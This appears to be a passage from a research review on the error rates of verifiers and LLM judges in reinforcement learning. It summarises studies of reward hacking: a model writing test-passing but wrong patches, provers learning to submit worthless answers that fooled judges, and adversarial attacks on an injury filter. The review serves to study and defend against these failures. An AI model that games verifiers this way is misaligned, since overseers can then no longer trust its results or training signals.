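Generated tests can also be wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Astropy or Django. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that passed the tests without behaving like the reference patch, and succeeded on 11 tasks. The same model then wrote new tests for a selection of tasks to catch such patches. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it.

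Rajan examined six rejections of this kind from a separate run and found an ordinary bug behind each. One test expected a Django function to decode special characters when its purpose is to encode them. An LLM judge had approved all six tests. (Two of them were aimed at supposedly wrong patches that were really copies of the reference, so no test could have accepted the reference and caught those.)

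Gupta and Joshi describe this result as trading false acceptances for false rejections. That happens only if someone uses the defective tests, which are easy to detect by running each new test on the reference patch. Rajan's procedure discards them, but the remaining tests are often too weak. In the runs that discarded defective tests, the judge approved 42 tests whose effect Rajan could check by running them, and 16 of these also accepted the wrong patch they were meant to catch.

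The 61.9% and the 53 tasks measure different faults. Rajan's defective tests fail on the reference patch, while the over-specific tests in SWE-ABS pass on it because they copy its behaviour. Finding over-specific tests requires running them on a different correct patch.

### One reference solution as the standard

Correct patches often differ from the reference. Rajan took three sets of patches that had passed their tests and compared them with the reference patches, using inputs that an LLM chose for each task. Two of the sets had been used to train coding models. The third came from the five models that scored highest on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, among those with downloadable patches.

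| Source of passing patches | Patches compared | Different result on a case the task describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 169 (19%) | 60 |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 81 (17%) | 26 |
| DeepSWE leaderboard | 1,344 | 542 (40%) | 12 |

LLMs made all the judgements, and the counts in the last column are cautious. On DeepSWE, for instance, a patch went to a stricter review only if two models agreed it was wrong, and that review left a further 15 cases undecided. Even so, most of the differences don't seem to be errors. In the SWE-smith data, the reviewer judged 91 of the 169 differing patches harmless because they differed only in things like the order or format of results. In 15 of the 91, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A verifier that required the reference's results would have rejected all 91, or 10% of the patches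 compared.

Zhang and colleagues hardened some of their tests while trying to avoid rejecting correct programs. They kept a new test only if it accepted the reference patch and every other passing patch that they had not confirmed to be wrong, and they required at least one such patch besides the reference for each task. An LLM reviewer checked 30 rejections by the resulting tests and agreed with all of them. But the safeguard made the tests less strict. Of the 224 tasks with a confirmed wrong patch, 81 got no new tests, usually because there was no second acceptable patch to check them against. On a later sample of passing patches, the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong ones.

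The same problem can arise with a learned verifier. If a developer gives an LLM judge one reference solution, or trains it on labels made by comparing solutions with one reference, the judge may mark any departure from that reference as an error. Requiring closer agreement will then catch more subtle errors but also reject more correct alternatives. Gupta and Joshi note that LLMs trained specifically as verifiers are more accurate than general ones but miss valid variants of an answer. Training a prover on such verdicts rewards it for imitating the reference.

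Zhang and colleagues found the offending line and switched it off, but a developer can't do that with a learned verifier. The developer can better check the verifier by giving it several correct solutions that come from different people or models and take different approaches, then measuring how many it accepts before and after hardening. Checking only that it accepts the reference solution isn't enough, for the same reason that running the pytest test on the reference patch isn't.

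## Can learned judges be hardened without losing correct answers?

Hardening a learned judge usually means retraining it, because it has no single faulty line of code that a developer can remove. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that this can be done without losing correct answers. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a text filter on examples written to deceive it. The filter became harder to fool and did as well as before on ordinary text.

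### A filter that was already strict

In their task, a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, and a classifier has to reject the new sentence if it introduces an injury, illness or death. The language model is the prover, and a sentence that introduces none of these is a correct solution. Like other verifiers, the classifier has to resist inputs designed to get past it, though it doesn't check any reasoning.

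The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled examples. Three rounds of attack followed:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

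After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far, removing an equal number of ordinary examples to keep the training set the same size.

The classifier's score is its estimated probability of an injury. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the strictest threshold that didn't make the stories noticeably worse, so they had contractors compare filtered with unfiltered sentences. If the two are equally good, contractors prefer the filtered one 50% of the time. For each classifier, the researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%. The resulting filters reject any sentence that scores above about 0.2%.

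| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a successful attack, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a successful attack, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious sentences accepted, out of 2,447 in a random test set | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences rejected in the same test set | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Attacks took twice as long although the filter rejected no more harmless sentences, so a stricter threshold can't explain the gain. The ROC curves on ordinary text also showed no meaningful difference. (The one-point fall in false rejection is probably not a real improvement. The classifiers after the first and second rounds rejected 27.0% and 27.8%, and each classifier was the best of 25 training runs.)

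But both filters rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, or roughly 25,000 in the test set. The system could tolerate this because the language model wrote another sentence after each rejection, up to 100 times, and many harmless sentences continue a story equally well. A prover working on a hard problem may find only one correct solution in many attempts, so a false rejection could leave it with none. Although the false-rejection rate was unchanged, many users of a verifier would therefore consider it too high.

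The gain in robustness was also limited. According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), Redwood originally aimed for a system that never produced an injurious sentence, as far as its developers could tell. But contractors could still defeat the final filter in under half an hour, and the researchers, using different strategies, found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

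Acceptance may have held up partly because the classifier also learned from many harmless passages that resembled attacks. People labelled about two-thirds of the 18,910 examples from the attack rounds as not injurious, often because a paraphrase had lost the injury. Ziegler and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Judges hardened against worthless answers

More recent work hardens LLM judges that compare a response with a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added 20,000 worthless responses to a judge's training data. The judge then accepted almost no such responses, and its agreement with human graders remained high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90). But agreement combines two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, so it doesn't show what share of correct answers the judge accepts.

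Gupta and Joshi describe a test of a hardened judge during RLVR. Fine-tuning the judge on inputs that had fooled it cut the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight of the collapses in which the prover had learned to exploit the judge. But a new search found further inputs that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi do not give an acceptance rate for correct answers.

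They also report some evidence on whether hardening leads to correct solutions being rejected, although it comes from scripts that grade AI agents' work, not from learned judges. Hardening the scripts reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the agents' success rate unchanged. That success rate would probably have fallen if the scripts had started to reject many correct solutions.

This kind of evidence is scarce. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of verifier error. Only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against false acceptances that a model can learn to exploit during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Resistance to one attack may not carry over to another. In another study they reviewed, a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps withstood attacks by an optimiser, but a prover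 learned to exploit it.

### A more accurate judge can be easier to fool

Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to robustness. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first examined rule-based checkers for mathematics, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average. They then tested LLM judges on the answers that one such checker had not accepted, including correct answers in forms the rules had failed to recognise. They also gave each judge 13 types of deceptive answer. The table shows results for the six types they present as representative.

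| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were correct | Deceptive answers accepted, by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not trained as a judge | 49% | 68% | 5.3–25.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model after training | 62% | 73% | 10.6–35.0% |
| General-Verifier | 86% | 90% | 3.6–28.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 62% | 79% | 0–0.4% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 78% | 90% | 0–1.1% |

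Training the first model as a judge improved its ROC curve on ordinary answers. The results of random guessing suggest that about 17% of the answers in this test were correct. If so, the model accepted about 5% of incorrect answers both before and after training, while its acceptance of correct ones rose by 13 percentage points. But five of the six types of deception worked more often on the trained version. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues used this version to reward a prover in reinforcement learning, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 steps, because the prover had learned to submit worthless answers that the trained judge accepted.

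The untrained version was not exploited in the same way, but this doesn't show that it was safe. It accepted more than a fifth of the answers for four types of deception, and the researchers suspect that their prover was too weak to discover these types.

The two xVerify models resisted nearly all the deceptions without rejecting everything. xVerify-0.5B-I accepted the same share of correct answers as R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. Throughout reinforcement learning, the rewards from xVerify-3B-Ia stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that these models are harder to fool because they give a verdict directly, whereas the other three first write out reasoning that a deceptive answer can influence. This is plausible, but the models also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output format.

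### Specialised judges and valid variants

xVerify models also appear in Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, a test of judges on 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Each question comes with a reference answer and a response from the model QwQ-32B, and human annotators decided whether the two agree. The responses contain no deliberate deceptions, so the test measures how judges handle ordinary errors and correct answers in unfamiliar forms.

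Li and colleagues conclude that specialised judges tend to be more accurate but fail to recognise valid variants of correct answers, while general models accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. The table shows results for judges given the complete response, where d is the estimated distance between the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers.

| Judge | Output limit | Accuracy | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted* | d |
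|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I (specialised) | 8 tokens | 90.0% | 85.5% | 6% | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 8 tokens | 83.5% | 93.7% | 25% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 4,000 tokens | 82.4% | 75.9% | 12% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 4,000 tokens | 91.1% | 93.7% | 11% | 2.8 |

Values marked with an asterisk (*) are calculated from the other two rates and the 45% of responses that were correct.

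The first two rows show the contrast that Li and colleagues describe. The specialised judge is stricter, but its higher d means it also separates correct from incorrect answers better. If it could be made lenient enough to match the general model's false-acceptance rate of 25%, the model behind d predicts that it would accept about 97% of correct answers.

The third row makes the contrast less certain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives its verdict directly, so a higher output limit should hardly affect it. Its accuracy barely changed, but its reported acceptance rate fell by 18 points, to well below that of the specialised judge. One of the two figures may be wrong. Qwen3-14B, a general model that reasons before answering, accepted more correct answers than xVerify-8B-I and was slightly more accurate. A judge can therefore be accurate without specialised training, but comparing different models can't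 show how that training affects acceptance.

Most of the specialised judge's false rejections were in mathematics. xVerify-8B-I accepted only 55.8% of correct answers in that subject, compared with between 91% and 97% in each of the other three. Qwen3-14B also had its lowest acceptance rate in mathematics, at 80.1%.

### Critics that invent bugs

Judges face crude deceptions and ordinary errors, but the hardest case is an error that someone has deliberately made hard to find. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic, CriticGPT, on such errors (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used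 these ratings to train CriticGPT through reinforcement learning. A critique had to find the bug to earn a good rating, but the contractors were also told to favour critiques without invented bugs or trivial complaints.

CriticGPT writes comments on quoted passages instead of giving a verdict. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. They could control this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and picking the one with the highest sum of a reward model's quality score and a bonus for each quoted passage. Increasing the bonus produces longer critiques that identify more real bugs but also make more false claims, much as a stricter threshold makes a verifier reject more solutions, both correct and incorrect.

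Training, by contrast, improved the balance itself. On code with naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without the search caught more bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training on ordinary data, and a larger share of CriticGPT's claims were true. Contractors improved the balance further when they started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted those they disagreed with. They produced fewer false claims than the critic alone at the same level of thoroughness.

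These results don't give an acceptance rate for correct code, because both main test sets contained only code with known bugs. Rejecting such code is right even if the critic invents a bug, but the same comment on correct code would lead to a false rejection. The search also forces the critic to quote at least one passage as faulty, so a developer who rejected code whenever the critic commented would reject every correct program.

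Another experiment comes closer to measuring false rejection. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of supposedly flawless answers that poorly, so CriticGPT did find real faults that people had missed. But in the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was minor or not real. The false-rejection rate also depends on how often CriticGPT reported problems in good answers, which McAleese and colleagues don't report.

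### Crude and subtle deceptions

These results might differ because crude deceptions are easier to separate from correct solutions than subtle errors are. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions, 40% of crude deceptions and 40% of subtle errors. Crude deceptions contain no solution, and correct responses almost never look that way, so training can in effect give the judge a separate check for a missing solution. If this check catches 99% of crude deceptions and flags 0.1% of correct solutions, the judge accepts only 0.4% of the deceptions and 89.9% of correct solutions. If no such check exists for subtle errors, the developer can only raise the acceptance threshold. With normally distributed scores, as in the earlier examples, cutting the acceptance of subtle errors to 5% would reduce the acceptance of correct solutions to 46%.

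The evidence on crude deceptions fits this account. Two of Huang, Zeng and colleagues' judges accepted the same share of correct answers, yet one accepted at most 0.4% of any type of deception and the other up to 35%. But a deception obvious to people may still fool a judge, even one better trained on ordinary answers. New inputs fooled the hardened judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which suggests that developers may also have to exclude crude deceptions one type at a time.

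The account works less well for subtle errors. It fits the stricter prompts and repeated checks that rejected more correct proofs, but Ziegler and colleagues' filter is a possible counterexample. The attacks that defeated it after training tended to imply an injury instead of describing one. In one, a character in the afterlife sees her father there. Training the filter to resist such attacks did not measurably increase wrong rejections. The test could have missed a small increase, because few random sentences resemble an implied injury and the filter may already have been rejecting many of those that do.

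Other cases also suggest that a verifier can catch subtle errors without rejecting many correct solutions. CriticGPT found more bugs than its closest comparison and made fewer false claims, and an ensemble of varied prompts caught most flawed proofs while rejecting relatively few correct ones. The prover–verifier game made its verifier better at picking out a correct solution, although nobody measured its acceptance rate.

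In most of these cases, the training or selection process penalised false alarms on material that resembled the errors. Ziegler and colleagues' data included harmless passages that looked like attacks, and McAleese and colleagues' contractors marked critiques down for invented bugs. The proof verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* regained its acceptance rate after training on repaired versions of flawed proofs. A judge trained to catch subtle errors may therefore reject fewer correct solutions if it also learns from correct solutions that resemble flawed ones, though none of these experiments varied that factor alone.

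The false rejections in *VerifyBench* need a different explanation. A judge may reject a correct answer in an unusual form, even if it resembles no error, only because it differs from the correct answers in the judge's training data. Li and colleagues recommend training specialised judges on more varied forms of correct answers. Hardening them against crude deceptions would not fix this problem. A prover failed to exploit xVerify-3B-Ia in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' experiment, but that judge accepted only 56.9% of the correct mathematics answers in *VerifyBench*.

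## What does a verifier that over-rejects do to the prover it trains or filters?

A verifier that rejects many correct solutions may still be useful, depending on how developers use its verdicts. If they only use the verdicts to pick solutions from a prover's attempts, a false rejection wastes a correct attempt. A false rejection also teaches the prover to avoid a correct solution if they train it on the verdicts.

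### Filtering a prover's attempts

Suppose a developer keeps sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one. Let c be the share of the prover's solutions that are correct, T the acceptance rate and F the false-acceptance rate. Dorner and colleagues give formulas for the cost and the result:

- average attempts per accepted solution = 1 / (Tc + F(1 − c));
- share of accepted solutions that are correct = Tc / (Tc + F(1 − c)).

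The table applies them to the earlier worked example with normally distributed scores, assuming that every error is subtle.

| Prover's solutions that are correct | Verifier | Attempts per accepted solution | Accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Original, threshold 0.5 | 1.2 | 57% |
| 50% | Original, threshold 2.5 | 5.3 | 82% |
| 50% | Retrained, threshold 0.5 | 2.0 | 93% |
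| 10% | Original, threshold 0.5 | 1.4 | 13% |
| 10% | Original, threshold 2.5 | 11.0 | 34% |
| 10% | Retrained, threshold 0.5 | 6.5 | 61% |

If half of the prover's solutions are correct, the stricter threshold needs about four times as many attempts but makes the result much more reliable. That trade-off is worthwhile when attempts take little compute, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues' story filter. It is less worthwhile on a hard problem, where only 10% of solutions are correct. Two-thirds of the solutions the strict verifier accepts are still wrong. In ten attempts, it has a 39% chance of accepting nothing and only a 27% chance of accepting at least one correct solution. The lenient verifier has a 62% chance of accepting at least one correct solution, but it also accepts about six wrong ones, so someone still has to find the right one.

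*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering helps most on problems of medium difficulty. GPT-4o checked 64 attempts at each problem without seeing the correct answer. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. On the hardest and easiest problems, it raised the share of correct solutions by at most 10 points.

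### The limit on what strictness can achieve

In the worked example, a developer can reach any level of accuracy among accepted solutions by raising the threshold and sampling more attempts, because the ratio of correct solutions to subtle errors keeps rising with the score. When half of all solutions are correct, a threshold of 4 makes 94% of accepted solutions correct, but it takes an average of 83 attempts to get one accepted.

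Real verifiers may have blind spots that stop the ratio from rising. Suppose a tenth of the subtle errors get the same scores as correct solutions. The verifier then accepts these errors as often as correct solutions at every threshold, so T can never be more than ten times F. Even the strictest threshold leaves at least 9% of accepted solutions wrong if half of all solutions are correct, and at least 47% if only a tenth are.

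Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If s is the slope of the ROC curve where the false-acceptance rate approaches zero, the accuracy of accepted solutions approaches

sc / (sc + 1 − c)

as the threshold rises. The slope in the example above is 10. There is one fortunate exception. If some threshold accepts a few correct solutions and no incorrect ones, the accepted solutions are all correct and the cost stays finite.

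The limit therefore depends on how the verifier treats its highest-scoring solutions, and tests at a lenient threshold provide almost no information about that. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can perform identically up to a given number of attempts per accepted solution and then diverge, one approaching perfect accuracy and the other zero. In one of their experiments, several verifiers gave similar results on a grade-school mathematics question when attempts were few but different results as the number grew. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the shortfall from the best possible result depends on the prover's coverage, which is roughly how likely the prover is to write the good solutions, as well as on the verifier's ROC curve.

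### How random errors weaken training

In RLVR, an accepted solution typically gets a reward of 1 and a rejected solution gets 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. It makes the solution more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

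Suppose the verifier's errors are random, so that every correct solution has the same chance T of acceptance and every incorrect one the same chance F. On average:

- the group's mean reward is Tc + F(1 − c);
- a correct solution's reward is above the mean by (T − F)(1 − c);
- an incorrect solution's reward is below the mean by (T − F)c.

T − F is Youden's J. Random errors multiply the learning signal by J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. The lenient and strict thresholds in the worked example both have a J of 0.24, so they would leave about a quarter of the signal.

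GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. Rad and colleagues include this step and derive how fast the share of correct solutions to a problem grows:

rate of change of c = η × (J/σ) × c²(1 − c)²,

where η is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The sign of J therefore decides whether c rises towards 1 or falls towards 0, and at a J of 0 it has no tendency to change. The last factor makes learning slow when the prover nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, and a prover that never writes a correct solution never starts to learn.

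Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They ran each program against unit tests, then flipped the verdict at random with chosen probabilities. Each result below is an average over five training runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

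| False rejection | False acceptance | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

As the formula predicts, the model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. Even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs, the model still learned something, as long as the verifier accepted no wrong ones. The collapse in the last row is faster than a J of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and automatically received no reward, lowering J further.

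### Why false acceptances did more damage

The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 percentage points, or about 8 of the 594 problems. Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are "especially dangerous". The division by σ could explain why, but it also suggests that their conclusion holds only for weak provers.

Suppose the model started with a 12.8% success rate on every problem. The verifier that makes only false rejections would then accept about 4% of its programs, and the one that makes only false acceptances would accept about 74%. Rewards vary less when nearly all of them are 0, so dividing by their standard deviation σ enlarges the signal more for the verifier that over-rejects. In groups of eight, the size Rad and colleagues used, the first update would be about 33% as strong as a perfect verifier's with false rejections alone, and about 27% as strong with false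 acceptances alone. The model's measured gains were 40% and 23% of its gain with a perfect verifier, so the estimates rank the two verifiers correctly and are roughly the right size.

By the same calculation, the two verifiers are equally good when the prover solves half of its problems, and above that point false rejections do more damage. Rad and colleagues' analysis of late training is consistent with this. After training time t, the share of wrong solutions shrinks in proportion to 1/t when there are false rejections and to 1/t² when there are none. They cite this as support for the experimental result, but it favours the verifier that never rejects a correct solution. Their experiment doesn't test this later stage, since even the best model solved only about a fifth of the problems.

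### Does over-rejection only slow the prover down?

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that, when J is positive, a prover will end up as accurate as one trained on perfect verdicts but take longer to get there. At a J of 0.5, it would need roughly twice as many steps. Their training runs were too short to confirm this. Developers also often penalise a prover for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so more training doesn't make up for a poor verifier.

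Random errors also harm some provers much more than the theory suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the verdicts on a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test when verdicts were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% when none were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

The pattern of errors matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises with three unit tests each. They flipped test results with 10% probability, so J was 0.8 in every condition, but they varied which results they flipped together. Each score is the highest average share of validation tests passed in that condition.

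| What was flipped together | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (correct results) | 0.900 |
| All results for a whole group of solutions | 0.891 |
| One test's results across a whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for a single solution | 0.864 |
| A single result | 0.854 |

Most of the noisy conditions had only two training runs, but the second model, GLM4 9B, also did better when errors affected whole groups. When whole groups were flipped, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training stayed within a point of the baseline at error rates up to 20%, though the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

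Isolated errors may do more harm because GRPO compares solutions within a group. Suppose all eight solutions in a group are correct. If the verifier accepts all eight or rejects all eight, they get the same reward and there is no update. But if it rejects only one, that solution's reward is 2.6 standard deviations below the group mean, and the update pushes the prover away from it. These pushes may cancel out over many groups if the errors are random, though they still add noise. They accumulate if the verifier always rejects the same kind of correct solution.

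False rejections by real checkers seem to fall in between. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though the attempts may fail together partly because the problem is hard.

### Should a developer maximise precision or J?

Gupta and Joshi list an unresolved conflict in the advice to developers. They say Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritising precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J. The evidence for putting precision first is thin. Plesner and colleagues state in the revised version of their paper that their experiment with unequal error rates can't isolate a trade-off between precision and acceptance.

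The two goals can require very different thresholds. The table uses the original verifier from the worked example, with half of all solutions correct and every error subtle. The last column gives the chance that the verifier rejects all eight solutions in a group, in which case GRPO learns nothing from that group.

| Threshold | Correct solutions accepted | Precision | J | Groups of eight with no acceptance |
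|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 57% | 0.24 | Almost none |
| 1.5 | 69% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.4% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 82% | 0.24 | 19% |
| 3.5 | 7% | 92% | 0.06 | 74% |

Someone maximising J would stop at 1.5, but someone who cares only about precision would go further, even though the verifier soon rejects nearly everything.

Which goal is better depends largely on whether the verifier's errors are random. Random errors average out, so a wrong solution that passes once will probably fail later, and correct solutions earn more reward than wrong ones in the long run if J is positive. But a test suite normally gives the same program the same verdict every time, so a wrong program that passes keeps earning full reward, and a correct one that fails never earns any.

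Dorner and colleagues prove that in that case, as the penalty for drifting from the original model goes to zero, the best policy in reinforcement learning approaches the original model's output after filtering by the verifier. The fully trained prover's accuracy therefore equals the filter's precision. In the example, that would be 57% with a threshold of 0.5 and 82% with a threshold of 2.5, although J is the same for both. If the errors were random and J were unchanged, both provers could approach 100% accuracy.

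The case for precision is stronger when a prover can learn to exploit the checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python". The prover's success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. Such a flaw may hardly affect J at the start, when few answers contain the word. A checker that always rejected a certain kind of correct answer, such as those in one language or style, could also hold a prover back, but it would not reward wrong answers.

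So a developer has good reason to choose a threshold stricter than the one that maximises J, especially if the prover is weak or the errors are repeatable. But precision alone isn't enough to decide how strict the threshold should be, because precision also depends on what share of the prover's solutions are correct, whereas T, F and J do not. Reporting both error rates avoids this problem. A developer also needs both rates to make the correction to the training signal that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

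### Average rates hide the hardest problems

A single pair of error rates can still mislead, because verifiers reject correct solutions more often when problems are hard. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as verifiers, without answer keys, on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often a range of models failed to solve it. As problems got harder, verifiers accepted a steadily smaller share of correct responses, while most showed no clear trend in how well they caught errors. According to figures from Gupta and Joshi, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest.

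Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve a problem themselves and compare the result with the response. If the verifier gets the problem wrong, it rejects a correct response because the answers don't match. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution, as judged by another model. These false rejections come from a lack of ability rather than strict instructions, and the pattern persisted when the researchers changed the prompt. A more lenient threshold would therefore recover some of the rejected correct solutions only by accepting more wrong ones.

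The effect on training could be large. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong solutions at every level of difficulty and has the false-rejection rates above. J is then 0.69 on the easiest quarter of problems and 0.21 on the hardest, so the training signal is weakest where the prover has the most left to learn. If only 5% of the prover's solutions to a hard problem are correct, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing a correct solution, but only a 19% chance of containing a correct one that the verifier accepts.

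J can be negative on some problems even when its average is well above zero. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers did worse than random guessing on hard reasoning questions, many of them multiple-choice with only a few options. If a verifier consistently gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct response because none matches its own answer. If the prover's wrong responses are split evenly between the two wrong options, the verifier accepts half of them, and J is −0.5. In Rad and colleagues' model, which treats each problem separately, training would make the prover worse at this question. A real prover might still improve if what it learned on other problems carried over.

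Zhou and colleagues didn't train provers, and an answer key would prevent many of these errors. Their results are most relevant to proofs and other work that a verifier has to judge without an answer key. Even with a key, false rejections can leave a prover less accurate. In a study by Xu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi include, a prover trained on a rule-based checker's verdicts learned more slowly at first and finished with an average score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected the false rejections. The average loss was under three points, but the loss on the hardest problems could be much larger.

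## Does a strict verifier push provers towards stereotyped solutions?

Most problems have several correct solutions. If a verifier wrongly rejects some kinds more often than others, it rewards the prover for writing the kinds it accepts more readily. Training may then narrow the range of correct solutions the prover writes, even if the prover still solves as many problems as before.

### Two equally correct styles

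Suppose a prover writes only correct solutions, half of them detailed and half terse. The verifier accepts 95% of the detailed ones and 75% of the terse ones. Each training step multiplies a style's share by exp(0.05 × its acceptance rate), then rescales both shares so that they add up to 1. Rad and colleagues derive an update of this form for a version of GRPO that penalises large changes to the prover. After n steps, the ratio of detailed to terse solutions is

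exp(0.05 × (0.95 − 0.75) × n) = exp(0.01n).

| Steps | Detailed solutions | Chance that two solutions differ in style | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 100 | 73% | 39% | 90% |
| 200 | 88% | 21% | 93% |
| 300 | 95% | 9% | 94% |

After 300 steps, the prover has almost stopped writing terse solutions, even though every solution was correct. The false-rejection rate on its output has fallen from 15% to 6%. A developer who tracked only that rate would think the verifier had improved, but the rate fell because the prover now writes fewer of the terse solutions that the verifier rejects.

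In this model, only the gap between the two acceptance rates matters. If the verifier accepts 75% of both styles, or 40% of both, each style's share stays the same. With rates of 99% and 97%, the detailed style reaches only a 57% share after 300 steps. Hardening the verifier therefore favours one style only if it adds more false rejections to the other. That seems likely for proofs, because over-strict verifiers reject proofs for omitting routine steps, which terse proofs do more often.

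If the model runs long enough, almost every solution ends up in the detailed style. A penalty for drifting from the original prover stops the shift earlier. According to a formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), each style's final share is proportional to its original share times exp(average reward/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. The detailed style would settle at 88% of solutions with τ = 0.1 and at 55% with τ = 1.

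### Provers that changed form to pass a checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a verifier rejects correct answers because of their form. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check the answers exactly, so the researchers could add errors of their choice to the verifier's judgments and still measure true accuracy. One rule rejected correct answers containing the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula, which models trained with an accurate verifier often use. Another rejected correct answers without the marker.

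The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@16 is the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@1 / pass@16 | OLMo3-7B: pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% / 91.0% | 93.5% / 96.2% |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2% / 88.8% | 93.0% / 95.2% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% / 90.2% | 84.6% / 90.0% |
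| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% / 89.4% | 80.0% / 87.0% |

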